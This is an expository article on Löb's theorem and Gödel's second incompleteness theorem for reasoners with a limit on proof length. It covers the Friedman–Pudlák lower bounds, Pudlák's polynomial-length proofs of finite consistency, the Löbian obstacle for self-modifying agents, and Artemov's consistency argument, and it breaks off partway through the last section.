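# Löb's theorem and incompleteness for reasoners with limited proof length

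## Background: proofs with a length limit and the problem of self-trust

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem concern what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, that is, cannot prove that no contradiction follows from its axioms. In 1955 Martin Löb published the more general result that such a theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. In both theorems, a sentence is provable if it has a proof of any length, even one too long for any person or machine to write down. Real reasoners, however, stop searching at some point. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 what happens to Gödel's theorem when proofs have a maximum length, and researchers who study idealised agents later asked the same about Löb's theorem. Both questions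 concern whether a length limit makes self-trust easier to achieve, where self-trust is a reasoner's ability to prove that its own proofs lead only to truths.

### Theories, codes and the provability sentence

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, so an algorithm can also check any finished proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* builds PA from Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has seven axioms for "add one", addition and multiplication. PA adds induction: for every formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of all numbers.

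Gödel's method of coding lets sentences about numbers express claims about proofs. The first step, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is to assign a number to each basic symbol. A formula is a sequence of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so a mechanical rule for encoding sequences as single numbers gives every formula and every proof a code. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on its code. An arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) is true exactly when x codes a proof of the formula with code y. The provability sentence for φ, written □φ, is "there is an x such that Prf(x, the code of φ)".

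The notations "PA ⊢ φ" and □φ look alike but mean different things. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, explains that "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim, made from outside the theory, that a PA proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence in the language of arithmetic, so it can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. Below, T stands for PA or any consistent extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.

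### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's argument needs only three facts about □, which logicians now call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a definite code, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof. D2 reflects the fact that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, put end to end, give a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 carried out inside T. (Some texts number D2 and D3 the other way round.)

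The argument also needs the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula C(x) there is a sentence B such that T ⊢ B ↔ C(the code of B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the common description of B as a sentence that asserts C of itself, since the lemma shows only that the two sides are equivalent in truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A. The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with each step written out separately. Assume T ⊢ □A → A.

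1. T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), by D1 from line 1.
3. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), by D2 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), by D2 applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. T ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □B → A, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. T ⊢ B, from lines 1 and 7.
9. T ⊢ □B, by D1 from line 8.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

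These ten lines don't track the length of any proof. Once proofs have a maximum length, every box needs a number, and each use of D1, D2 or D3 changes that number.

Löb's theorem answered a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability. If T ⊢ B ↔ □B, then T ⊢ □B → B, so T proves B by Löb's theorem. Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is a contradiction, written ⊥. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence Con(T) that expresses the consistency of T, so if T proves Con(T), it also proves ⊥. Gödel's own proof used a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent.

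The principle □φ → φ is called reflection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) treats a system's proof of this principle as the formal counterpart of trusting itself about φ. It describes Löb's theorem as showing that a system can trust itself in this way only if it can already prove φ.

Pavel Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, considers T's failure to prove its own consistency unimportant in itself. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) in T would not reassure anyone who doubted T. For Pudlák, the important result is a corollary, that no single theory proves the consistency of all the other consistent theories. His point about evidence is fair, but it is less relevant to a reasoner that has no doubts about T and wants to use reflection as a step in further arguments, because Löb's theorem rules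 out that step whether or not the reasoner trusts T.

The second theorem also depends on how one expresses provability as a formula. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If the theory is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet the theory can prove its own "consistency" as expressed with Rosser's predicate, because that predicate does not satisfy all the conditions the theorem requires.

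### Measuring length in symbols

Proof length here means the number of symbols in the proof. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) distinguishes this from the number of lines, which can be far smaller because one line may hold a very long formula. The number of symbols is the natural measure for a reasoner with limited resources because it corresponds to computing time. The budget of a reasoner or program is the largest proof length it will search or accept.

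Proof length depends somewhat on the proof calculus. Translating a proof from one of the usual calculi to another increases its length at most polynomially, from n to no more than a constant times a fixed power of n. Differences of that size don't matter for most results in the field. Calculi without the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas, are the main exception to this polynomial bound. Rewriting an ordinary proof without cuts can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

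The length of a proof also depends on how numbers are written. Textbooks often name n by writing n copies of the successor symbol S in front of 0, so naming one million takes a million symbols and could exceed the length limit by itself. Pudlák uses binary numerals, which take about log k symbols for a number k. The number 13, whose binary digits are 1101, becomes 1 + 2·(0 + 2·(1 + 2·1)), and one million needs only twenty binary digits.

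With such names, we can write the length limit into the sentences themselves. The bounded box □_k φ is the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". The finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", which is ¬□_n ⊥. The classical □φ is equivalent to "for some k, □_k φ", and the classical Con(T) is equivalent to "for all n, Con_T(n)". For a fixed theory, Con_T(n) is only about log n symbols long, although the number of strings it covers grows exponentially with n.

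### A short proof exists, T proves it exists, T proves it does not

A length limit makes it easy to confuse three claims about a sentence φ and a number k. The first is that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, which is a fact about strings. The second is that T proves □_k φ. The third is that T proves ¬□_k φ, which means T proves that φ has no proof within the limit.

Only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, so an algorithm can check whether any of them is a proof of φ. T can reproduce that computation, so it proves □_k φ if φ has a proof within the limit and ¬□_k φ otherwise. If T is consistent, it never proves the false one of these two statements.

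The unbounded box behaves quite differently. T never proves ¬□φ for any φ, even when it is obvious from outside T that φ has no proof. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a proof in T that some φ is unprovable would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A proof of □φ also doesn't guarantee that φ has a proof. For example, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a theory that is consistent, again by Gödel's theorem, but proves that a contradiction is derivable from its own axioms.

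A proof of □_k φ or of ¬□_k φ has its own length, separate from k. To show that a given proof exists, T can name its code and verify it step by step. The length of this verification is the verification overhead, and Pudlák takes it as a basic fact that a polynomial in the length of the given proof is enough. A direct proof that no proof exists within the limit is far longer, because it must list every candidate and find the fault in each. If proofs are written in binary, more than 10^30 strings have at most 100 symbols. Friedman asked how long the shortest proof of ¬□_k φ must be when φ is a contradiction.

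### One proof for all n, or one proof for each

If T is consistent, no string proves a contradiction in it, so the finite check gives a proof of Con_T(n) for each n. But T does not prove the single sentence "for all n, Con_T(n)", since that sentence is Con(T).

T can prove Con_T(n) for each n without proving the general statement because proofs are finite. Each check runs through more strings than the one before, and a single proof can contain only finitely many checks. To prove the general statement, T would need an argument that covers every n at once, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Some structures that satisfy T's axioms contain "infinite" elements larger than every ordinary number, and one of these may satisfy the formula for coding a proof of a contradiction. In such a structure, Con_T(n) is true for every ordinary n but the general statement is false.

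A uniform proof, a single proof that covers all values of n, is different from a separate proof for each n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the Barcan formula, a principle from modal logic. Under this principle, if A(x) is provable for every x, then "for all x, A(x)" is provable. The principle fails for provability in PA, and the encyclopedia's counterexample is the formula "x does not code a proof of ⊥".

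T also proves that for every n, the sentence Con_T(n) is provable in T. The argument inside T has two cases for each n. If no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, the finite check supplies a proof of Con_T(n). If one does, T proves every sentence, including Con_T(n). T still cannot conclude that Con_T(n) holds for every n, because that step requires reflection.

The same distinction applies to reflection. For each particular φ and k, T proves □_k φ → φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves φ; if not, T proves ¬□_k φ. The implication follows in either case. The uniform version, "for all k, □_k φ → φ", is equivalent to □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves φ. The bounded instances are of little use when proved by this case-by-case method, because T must either prove φ or search through every possible short proof, which is the work that trusting proofs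 was meant to avoid.

A uniform proof of "for all n, φ(n)", where there is one, also yields each instance by substitution, which adds only about log n symbols for a fixed formula φ. If the instances are proved separately, the lengths of their proofs may grow quickly with n.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on what it can prove has a practical use for self-trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft that models self-modification by agents whose decision rules approve building highly similar agents. Before it switches on a successor, the agent wants a proof that the successor's conclusions will be true. It cannot check those conclusions beforehand, since a successor is useful largely for proving things that the agent has not. It therefore needs to prove in general that whatever the successor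 proves, within some broad class of sentences, is true. If the successor reasons in the same theory T, this is reflection for T, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only for sentences that T already proves. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that the agent has this problem even before any modification, because it cannot affirm the soundness of its present reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe the obstacle as serious for agents that rely on proof, and work instead with agents that maximise expected utility.

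### Positions on length limits

Logicians and agent theorists have drawn at least five conclusions about what length limits do to these theorems, and not all of them conflict.

The view that incompleteness persists in finite form comes mainly from Friedman and Pudlák. Friedman proved in the 1970s that T's proofs of Con_T(n) cannot be very short compared with n. Pudlák conjectures that the proofs must be much longer when a theory proves the corresponding statements about a sufficiently stronger theory.

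The view that bounded self-trust is possible with reasonably short proofs also goes back to Pudlák, who answered Friedman's question by showing that proofs of polynomial length suffice for many standard theories. Lower and upper bounds on proof length are mathematically compatible, but people disagree about which should count as the finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem and whether polynomial-length proofs are short enough for a reasoner to use.

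Dan Willard constructed weak systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency because they lack some of what Gödel's argument requires. The range of such systems depends on how weak a theory can be before the second incompleteness theorem stops applying. A version of the theorem holds even for Q, although logicians dispute whether the relevant sentence still expresses consistency in so weak a theory.

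A more conventional response is to add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The extended theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the same problem arises again, but its proofs can be shorter. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that no computable function bounds how much new axioms can shorten the proofs of old theorems. Pudlák finds this disturbing for anyone who hopes to show that a famous conjecture has no feasible proof, since one simple and plausible extra axiom could make such a proof possible.

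Andrew Critch introduced the view that Löb's theorem still applies to bounded reasoners. His version limits the length of the proofs that each box (provability operator) refers to, and it can help these reasoners as well as hinder them. FairBot_k is a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Levine lists as an open question how large k must be for a specific proof system.

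## Incompleteness survives length limits: the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound

When Friedman asked how long a proof of Con_T(n) must be, he had already proved a lower bound. It appears in his unpublished manuscript *On the Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness Problems* (Ohio State University, June 1979). In *Goedel's Second*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (2017) recalls an estimate of about n^(1/4) symbols. Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) credit him with the same figure in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*.

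Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *On the Structure of Initial Segments of Models of Arithmetic*, trace the work on these bounds to Craig Smoryński's chapter in a 1985 book about Friedman's research. In 1986 Pudlák published a proof of the lower bound, together with the polynomial upper bound that settled Friedman's question, and in 1987 he raised the lower bound to almost n. In December 2017 Friedman gave a simpler argument and asked for actual numbers for formal systems close to the way mathematicians write proofs. He had tried to find such numbers in 1979, and he described their status as "rather unclear".

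### The theorem and its hypotheses

In his handbook chapter on proof length, Pudlák gives the result in roughly this form:

**Theorem (Friedman, Pudlák).** Let T be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic Q and whose set of axioms is in NP. Then there is an ε > 0 such that, for every n, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has more than n^ε symbols.

The exponent ε depends on T but not on n. If ε is 1/2, for example, a proof of Con_T(n) needs more than √n symbols.

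A set of strings is in NP if every member has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The axioms of PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory satisfy this condition because an algorithm can recognise them quickly without any certificate. The condition matters because T will have to verify its own proofs, and even a short proof could take a very long time to check if the axioms were very hard to recognise.

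The lower bound also requires T to be consistent. If T had a thousand-symbol proof of a contradiction, then for any n it could derive Con_T(n) from that contradiction in little more than a thousand symbols plus the length of the sentence Con_T(n).

The only obvious lower bound on the proof length is about log n, the length of the sentence Con_T(n) itself. Krajíček's lecture notes *Proof complexity and arithmetic* point out that nothing else about the sentence forces its proof to be long. The theorem's bound of n^ε eventually exceeds log n by any constant factor, however small the positive number ε is, so the theorem is a real restriction for large n.

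### How long it takes T to check a proof

The exponent comes from the overhead of verifying a proof, which is polynomial in the proof's length. Suppose that φ has a proof d of at most m symbols and that T proves □_m φ by checking d.

Pudlák represents the check as a run of a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and records the whole run as a string of zeros and ones. The record is correct exactly when each small group of its bits has one of a few permitted forms, and the number of such groups is polynomial in m. The condition on each group is a simple true statement about particular bits, so it has a short proof in Q. Combining these proofs in T gives a proof that a correct record exists, and hence that φ has a proof of at most m symbols. This proof has length at most p(m) for some polynomial p.

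This estimate relies on binary numerals. The code of d has roughly m binary digits, so writing the code alone with successor symbols would take about 2^m symbols.

The argument also needs some care in a theory as weak as Q, which cannot prove general laws such as the commutativity of addition. Pudlák handles this with a lemma about a stronger theory, IΔ₀ + Exp, which has induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers and an axiom that exponentiation is always defined. If IΔ₀ + Exp proves such a formula for all x, then Q proves each instance, and the length of the proof for the number n is polynomial in log n. Q can therefore prove any particular case that the check requires without proving the general law.

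### The proof, step by step

The argument follows Gödel's but tracks proof length at each step. Below, we call a proof *short* if its length is at most a fixed power of log m.

1. **A sentence about its own proof length.** The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a free variable. It supplies a formula δ(x) for which T proves "for all x, δ(x) ↔ ¬□_x δ(x)". Substituting the binary numeral for m gives a short proof of δ(m) ↔ ¬□_m δ(m). Pudlák gives the intended meaning of the sentence as "I do not have a T-proof of length ≤ n", with n in the place of m.

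2. **δ(m) has no proof of at most m symbols.** Suppose it had one. By step 1, T would then prove ¬□_m δ(m) with only slightly more than m symbols. T would also prove □_m δ(m) with at most p(m) symbols, by verifying the supposed proof. The two together are a contradiction in T. Its length, which we can call q(m), is at most a constant times p(m). Since T is consistent, the supposed proof does not exist, and so δ(m) is true.

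3. **T derives δ(m) from a finite consistency statement.** T can carry out the reasoning of step 2 for all m at once. This gives a single proof in T of "for all x, □_x δ(x) → ¬Con_T(q(x))". Together with step 1, it yields "for all x, Con_T(q(x)) → δ(x)". Substituting m gives a short proof of Con_T(q(m)) → δ(m).

4. **A proof of consistency becomes a proof of δ(m).** Let L be the length of the shortest proof of Con_T(q(m)). Adding the short proof from step 3 turns it into a proof of δ(m). By step 2 every proof of δ(m) has more than m symbols, so L is greater than m minus a fixed power of log m.

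5. **The exponent.** Put n = q(m). If p has degree d, then n is at most a constant times m^d, and m is at least a constant times n^(1/d). A proof of Con_T(n) therefore needs at least about n^(1/d) symbols. If n is not exactly q(m) for any m, take the largest m for which q(m) is below n. Con_T(n) implies Con_T(q(m)) by a short proof, so the same estimate holds. Choosing ε a little below 1/d absorbs the constants for large n, and a smaller ε takes care of the finitely many remaining values.

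The uniform proof in step 3 is essential. If each m needed its own proof that wrote out and refuted candidate proofs of δ(m), the derivation of δ(m) from Con_T(q(m)) could be longer than m, and step 4 would give no information about L. Because T has one general proof, the only extra proof length for each m comes from substituting a numeral.

Each of the three derivability conditions from the proof of Löb's theorem has a version here that tracks proof length. D1, the passage from a proof of φ to a proof of □φ, now takes p(m) symbols. D2 corresponds to joining two proofs, which gives a proof slightly longer than their combined length. D3 corresponds to T's proof that the overhead is at most p, which step 3 uses. Pudlák therefore assumes in his main lemma both that the overhead estimate is true and that T can prove it.

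Unlike Gödel's sentence G, which has no proof in T, δ(m) can be proved by checking every string of at most m symbols. This proof is exponentially long, and the theorem concerns how long proofs of δ(m) must be.

Friedman's version of the argument assumes only that T has no proof of a contradiction in at most k symbols, which is weaker than assuming that T is consistent. Ignoring terms that are negligible compared with k, he concludes that T has no proof of Con_T(k) in at most f(k) symbols, where f is the inverse of the verification overhead h. This holds even for an inconsistent theory, provided that its shortest proof of a contradiction has more than k symbols. Both the hypothesis and the conclusion are about finitely many strings.

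### Gödel's second theorem as a corollary

The ordinary second incompleteness theorem follows from the lower bound. Suppose T had a proof of "for all n, Con_T(n)" with c symbols. Substituting the binary numeral for a particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) with about c + log n symbols. Since c is fixed, this is less than n^ε for large n, which contradicts the lower bound.

For example, suppose the uniform proof has one million symbols and ε is 1/2. The sentence Con_T(10^16) would then have a proof only slightly longer than a million symbols, but the lower bound requires at least 10^8. If the uniform proof were longer, the contradiction would appear at a larger n. The reasoning isn't circular, since none of the five steps above uses Gödel's theorem.

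Pudlák calls this way of proving Gödel's theorem unnatural, but he allows that because of it, Friedman's bound could be called the finite version of the theorem. He would prefer to reserve that name for his conjecture about stronger theories, if someone proves it.

The roundabout method has also led to new results about weak theories. Samuel Buss's theories of bounded arithmetic, such as S^1_2, cannot prove that exponentiation is always defined. S_2 extends S^1_2 with more induction, but whether it proves more theorems is a difficult open problem. One way to separate the two would be to show that S_2 proves S^1_2 consistent, at least for proofs in which every quantifier has an explicit bound. Pudlák used estimates of the length of finite consistency proofs to show that S_2 cannot prove even this restricted statement, so that approach fails.

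Length estimates also strengthen the second incompleteness theorem. A definable cut in T is a formula I(x) that, provably in T, defines an initial stretch of the numbers that contains 0 and is closed under adding 1. Every ordinary number satisfies I, but T may be unable to prove that all numbers do. Pudlák shows that T can't prove Con_T(x) even for just the numbers x in the cut. T proves each instance I(n) with only about (log n)² symbols, so if it also proved "for all x, I(x) → Con_T(x)", it could prove Con_T(n) in about that many symbols. For large n, this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound. Consequently, T remains consistent when we add the statement that some number in the cut bounds the length of a proof of a contradiction.

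Krajíček and Pudlák applied the bound to structures that satisfy T's axioms but contain infinite elements. In their paper on initial segments, T is at least as strong as IΔ₀ + Exp, and M is any countable structure of this kind with infinite elements a and c, where c is no larger than a. They construct another structure K that satisfies T's axioms and agrees with M about all numbers up to a, but in which some element codes a proof of a contradiction with at most a^c symbols. If M already has a contradiction of length a^k for some ordinary number k, then M itself serves as K. Otherwise, the lower bound holds inside M, and no proof there establishes Con_T(a^c) in only a^k symbols. The denial of Con_T(a^c) is then consistent with the facts about numbers up to a, so those facts don't determine whether T has a contradiction of length a^c. This improved on earlier results by Petr Hájek and Robert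 Solovay, whose contradictions were much longer.

### Counting lines instead of symbols

The theorem measures proof length in symbols, and the corresponding question about lines is harder. Pudlák reports an observation by Matthias Baaz that Kreisel's Conjecture implies no fixed number of lines is enough to prove Con_T(n) for every n. The conjecture is that if some fixed number of lines is enough to prove φ(n) for every n, then T proves "for all n, φ(n)". A fixed number of lines for Con_T(n) would therefore mean that T proves its own consistency. The argument gives no growth rate comparable to n^ε, and it applies only to theories that satisfy the conjecture.

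### Improving the exponent

Since the exponent is one over the degree of the overhead, checking proofs with less overhead gives a stronger lower bound. Krajíček and Pudlák credit Pudlák's 1987 paper with the general principle that the lower bound is proportional to the inverse of the overhead. They needed this sharper analysis to obtain a single exponent for all the theories IΣ₁, IΣ₂, IΣ₃ and so on, which are the fragments of PA that limit induction to formulas of increasing complexity. Pudlák's 1986 theorem gave each fragment an exponent but did not guarantee a common one.

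Friedman's figures also show how much the bound depends on the overhead. In 1979 he assumed that verifying a proof of n symbols takes about n² symbols. His argument applied this estimate twice, which produced a fourth power and hence the bound n^(1/4). His 2017 argument applies it only once and so gives n^(1/2). By then he also thought that squaring was much too pessimistic, and he expected the true overhead to be n multiplied by something like a logarithm. He suggested looking for the smallest possible overhead by induction on the length of the proof, with careful treatment of its last step, and asked whether the overhead itself has a lower bound.

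Pudlák's 1987 result fits this expectation. He proved that a proof of Con_T(n) needs at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols, which corresponds to an overhead of about m(log m)². The bound is for a calculus with Rosser's C-rule. Once a proof has established that something satisfies φ, this rule allows it to introduce a new name c and continue with φ(c). In an ordinary calculus, the proof may have to carry the assumption φ(y) through many lines. Pudlák says that the rule apparently shortens some proofs, although he could not prove that it does. He also thinks the same bound probably holds for natural deduction, where a proof can assume φ(y) once and reason from it.

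A bound of n/(log n)² can't be improved much, because some theories have proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is proportional to n in the same calculus. Friedman is concerned with the constants. The details of the proof calculus, the coding and the notation hardly matter for the classical second theorem, but they matter a great deal in the finite version, where a change of notation can multiply the bound by a large factor.

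### The bound in numbers

The constants would help answer a question from Chow (2018), *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*. Nelson was a mathematician who doubted PA's consistency. Chow considered the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 of length less than 2^1000, and wanted good bounds on the length of the shortest proof of this statement in various systems. Friedman referred him to the work on finite consistency.

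The table gives the lower bound for Chow's value of n and for n = 10^12, a length closer to what computers can handle. The figures omit all constants and use base-2 logarithms.

| Verification overhead | Lower bound | n = 10^12 | n = 2^1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| degree 16 | n^(1/16) | about 6 | about 6.5 × 10^18 |
| degree 4 | n^(1/4) | 1,000 | about 2 × 10^75 |
| degree 2 | n^(1/2) | 10^6 | about 3 × 10^150 |
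| about m(log m)² | n/(log n)² | about 6 × 10^8 | about 10^295 |

With an overhead of degree 16, the theorem's lower bound is n^(1/16), which is only six symbols at n = 10^12. That is useless, because any proof of Con_T(10^12) contains a numeral for 10^12, which has forty binary digits. The bound doesn't exceed the number of binary digits of n until n is about 3 × 10^32. The theorem guarantees only that some positive ε exists, so whether it gives a useful bound for practical values of n depends on how large ε is.

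For Chow's question, the last two rows rule out any proof in PA that a person or computer could write down, unless the ignored constants are extraordinarily small. The same applies to a weaker theory whose axioms are all axioms of PA, because its proofs are also proofs in PA, so working in such a theory would not help to persuade a sceptic about PA. In a theory that proves Con(PA), the statement follows by substitution with several thousand extra symbols, but the sceptic would have little reason to trust that theory.

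These lengths are enormous because n is large, and every bound in the table is below n. A proof of 6 × 10^8 symbols would take about 0.6 gigabytes at one byte per symbol, and a computer could check it. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out feasible proofs of Con_T(n) when proofs of n symbols are feasible.

The theorem limits how far beyond its budget a reasoner can prove T free of contradictions. With a budget of b symbols and an overhead of p, the reasoner cannot prove Con_T(n) once n is larger than about p(b). For a budget of one million symbols, this limit is 10^12 if the overhead has degree 2, and about 9 × 10^8 by the 1987 bound. Neither limit rules out a proof of Con_T(10^6), which covers every proof within the reasoner's own budget. By the 1987 bound, such a proof needs at least about 2,500 of the million symbols, again ignoring constants.

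## Bounded self-trust is affordable: short proofs of finite consistency

The Friedman–Pudlák lower bound allows proofs of Con_T(n) short enough for a bounded reasoner, but it doesn't show that such proofs exist. A proof that ruled out each string separately would be far too long, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^1301 strings of 1,000 symbols. Pudlák's 1986 answer to Friedman was that T has proofs of polynomial length, for what Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, call a large class of natural theories. Pudlák notes that the analogy with Gödel's theorem suggests the opposite. If the length grows as n^3, for example, and we ignore constants, a proof of Con_T(1000) has about a billion symbols, which a computer can check.

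### Truth for formulas of limited depth

The usual argument for a theory's consistency is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Every line of every proof is then true, so no proof can end in 0 = 1, which is false. T cannot carry out this argument for all its proofs at once, because by Tarski's undefinability theorem no formula of T defines truth for all of T's sentences.

A proof of at most n symbols, however, contains only formulas of at most n symbols. The depth of these formulas, meaning how many levels deep their connectives and quantifiers are nested, is therefore also at most n. So T needs only a partial truth definition, a formula Tr_n(x, y) that defines truth for formulas up to depth n, where x is the code of a formula and y is a sequence of values for its variables.

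Logicians already knew that partial truth definitions exist. Pudlák had to show that they can be short and that T has short proofs of their basic properties. The natural construction goes up one level at a time, using Tarski's clauses:

- "not A" is true if A is not true;
- "A → B" is true if B is true whenever A is;
- "for all z, A" is true if A is true for every value of z.

The word "true" occurs four times on the right-hand sides, counting the implied one in "whenever A is". If we replace each occurrence with Tr_n to obtain Tr_(n+1), the length roughly quadruples at every level, so Tr_10 contains more than a million copies of Tr_0.

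Robert Solovay found a way to use only one copy per level, and Pudlák describes it in his handbook chapter. Two statements R(a) and R(b) can share a single R, because together they are equivalent to "for every z, if z is a or z is b, then R(z)". This doesn't work directly for Tarski's clauses, since some of them require a formula to be true and others require it to be untrue. Solovay therefore defined the relation "formula x has truth value v", where 0 stands for true and any other value for false. "A is untrue" then becomes "A has a value other than 0", which also asserts that the relation holds, so all the occurrences can be merged. Each level now adds a fixed number of symbols, so the length of Tr_n is proportional to n, or to n log n if every level uses new variables.

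T's proofs of Tarski's clauses stay short for a similar reason. We get the proof for each level from the proof for the level below by adding a fixed pattern of steps, into which we substitute the current truth definitions. T only needs to be sequential, meaning that it contains Q and can code finite sequences of its objects and extend any sequence by any object. Even very weak fragments of arithmetic and set theory are sequential.

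### From true lines to finite consistency

For a given n, let σ(x) be the formula "in every T-proof of at most x symbols and depth at most n, every line is true according to Tr_n". T then proves Con_T(n) as follows.

1. T proves that its axioms of depth at most n are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth.
2. T proves σ(0). It also proves "for all x, σ(x) → σ(x + 1)", because the last line of a proof is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines.
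3. T derives σ(1), σ(2) and so on up to σ(n), one after another.
4. T proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n, so no proof of at most n symbols contains it.

Every step has polynomial length. Step 3 applies one implication n times, so it works even if T has no induction axiom for a formula as complex as σ. T also has a much shorter proof of σ(n) from σ(0), which uses a definable cut where σ holds, closed under addition and multiplication, and builds up n from its binary numeral. For n = 1,000,000, this takes about twenty rounds of doubling and adding.

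The construction proves bounded reflection as well as consistency. If a sentence φ has a proof of at most n symbols, σ(n) implies that φ is true according to Tr_n, and T has a short proof that this is equivalent to φ. T therefore proves □_n φ → φ in polynomial length, even if φ is false, without finding a proof of φ or searching through the candidates. This removes the case-by-case work that made bounded reflection look useless. A single proof of σ(n) covers every sentence the reasoner could prove in n symbols, and the reasoner can write that proof before starting any search.

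None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem. Tr_n is a different formula for each n, so the proofs of □_n φ → φ do not combine into one proof of □φ → φ.

### Axiom schemes and the linear bound

Step 1 is easiest when T has finitely many axioms. For each axiom, T proves the axiom and proves that it is equivalent to the statement that it is true, so T can prove the axioms true one at a time. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and the number with at most n symbols grows exponentially with n, but one induction axiom for the formula Tr_n is enough to handle them. It implies that any formula of depth at most n that is true of 0, and true of x + 1 whenever it is true of x, is true of every number. Pudlák's polynomial bound covers theories with schemes of a suitable form, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

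Some theories probably have no short proofs of their own finite consistency. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a stronger theory T whose finite consistency S cannot prove in polynomial length. Assuming such a T exists, he follows a suggestion by Fedor Pakhomov and adds to S, for every number N, the axiom "N does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". S already proves each of these axioms by calculation, so the new theory has exactly the same theorems as S. Yet it has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency, because a proof that its axioms are true would have to establish the finite consistency of T. Whether a reasoner has short proofs of its own finite consistency may therefore depend on how it lists its axioms as well as on what they imply.

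In 1987 Pudlák improved the upper bound to a constant times n for finitely axiomatized sequential theories, such as Gödel–Bernays set theory (which extends Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with classes), using a calculus with Rosser's C-rule. He explains that T can prove Tarski's clauses up to depth d in about d² symbols. Any contradiction with a proof of n symbols also has a proof whose formulas have depth at most about √n, so the truth definition only has to reach that depth, which takes about n symbols. The doubling shortcut keeps the rest of the proof within the same bound.

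Apart from constants, this nearly matches the 1987 lower bound, but the constants matter to a reasoner with limited proof length. Suppose that a proof of Con_T(n) takes 1,000·n symbols. A reasoner limited to 10^9 symbols can then certify all proofs of up to a million symbols. If the proof takes n^4 symbols instead, the same limit covers proofs of only about 178 symbols. Both formulas are illustrative, since Pudlák's theorems give no constants and his handbook chapter gives no specific power for PA.

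### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

In *The Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2019) uses partial truth definitions to support a bolder claim, with no limit on proof length. He argues that the consistency of PA is a scheme of separate statements, "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction" and so on, and that PA can prove this scheme.

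Mathematicians already treat some schemes this way. They say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that a property holds of all numbers if it holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, although no single sentence of PA expresses this principle for every formula. The textbook proof is a recipe for deriving any given instance from ordinary induction. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, calls such a recipe a selector. A selector proof of a scheme F(0), F(1), F(2), … consists of a computable function s and an ordinary PA proof of "for all x, s(x) codes a PA proof of F(x)".

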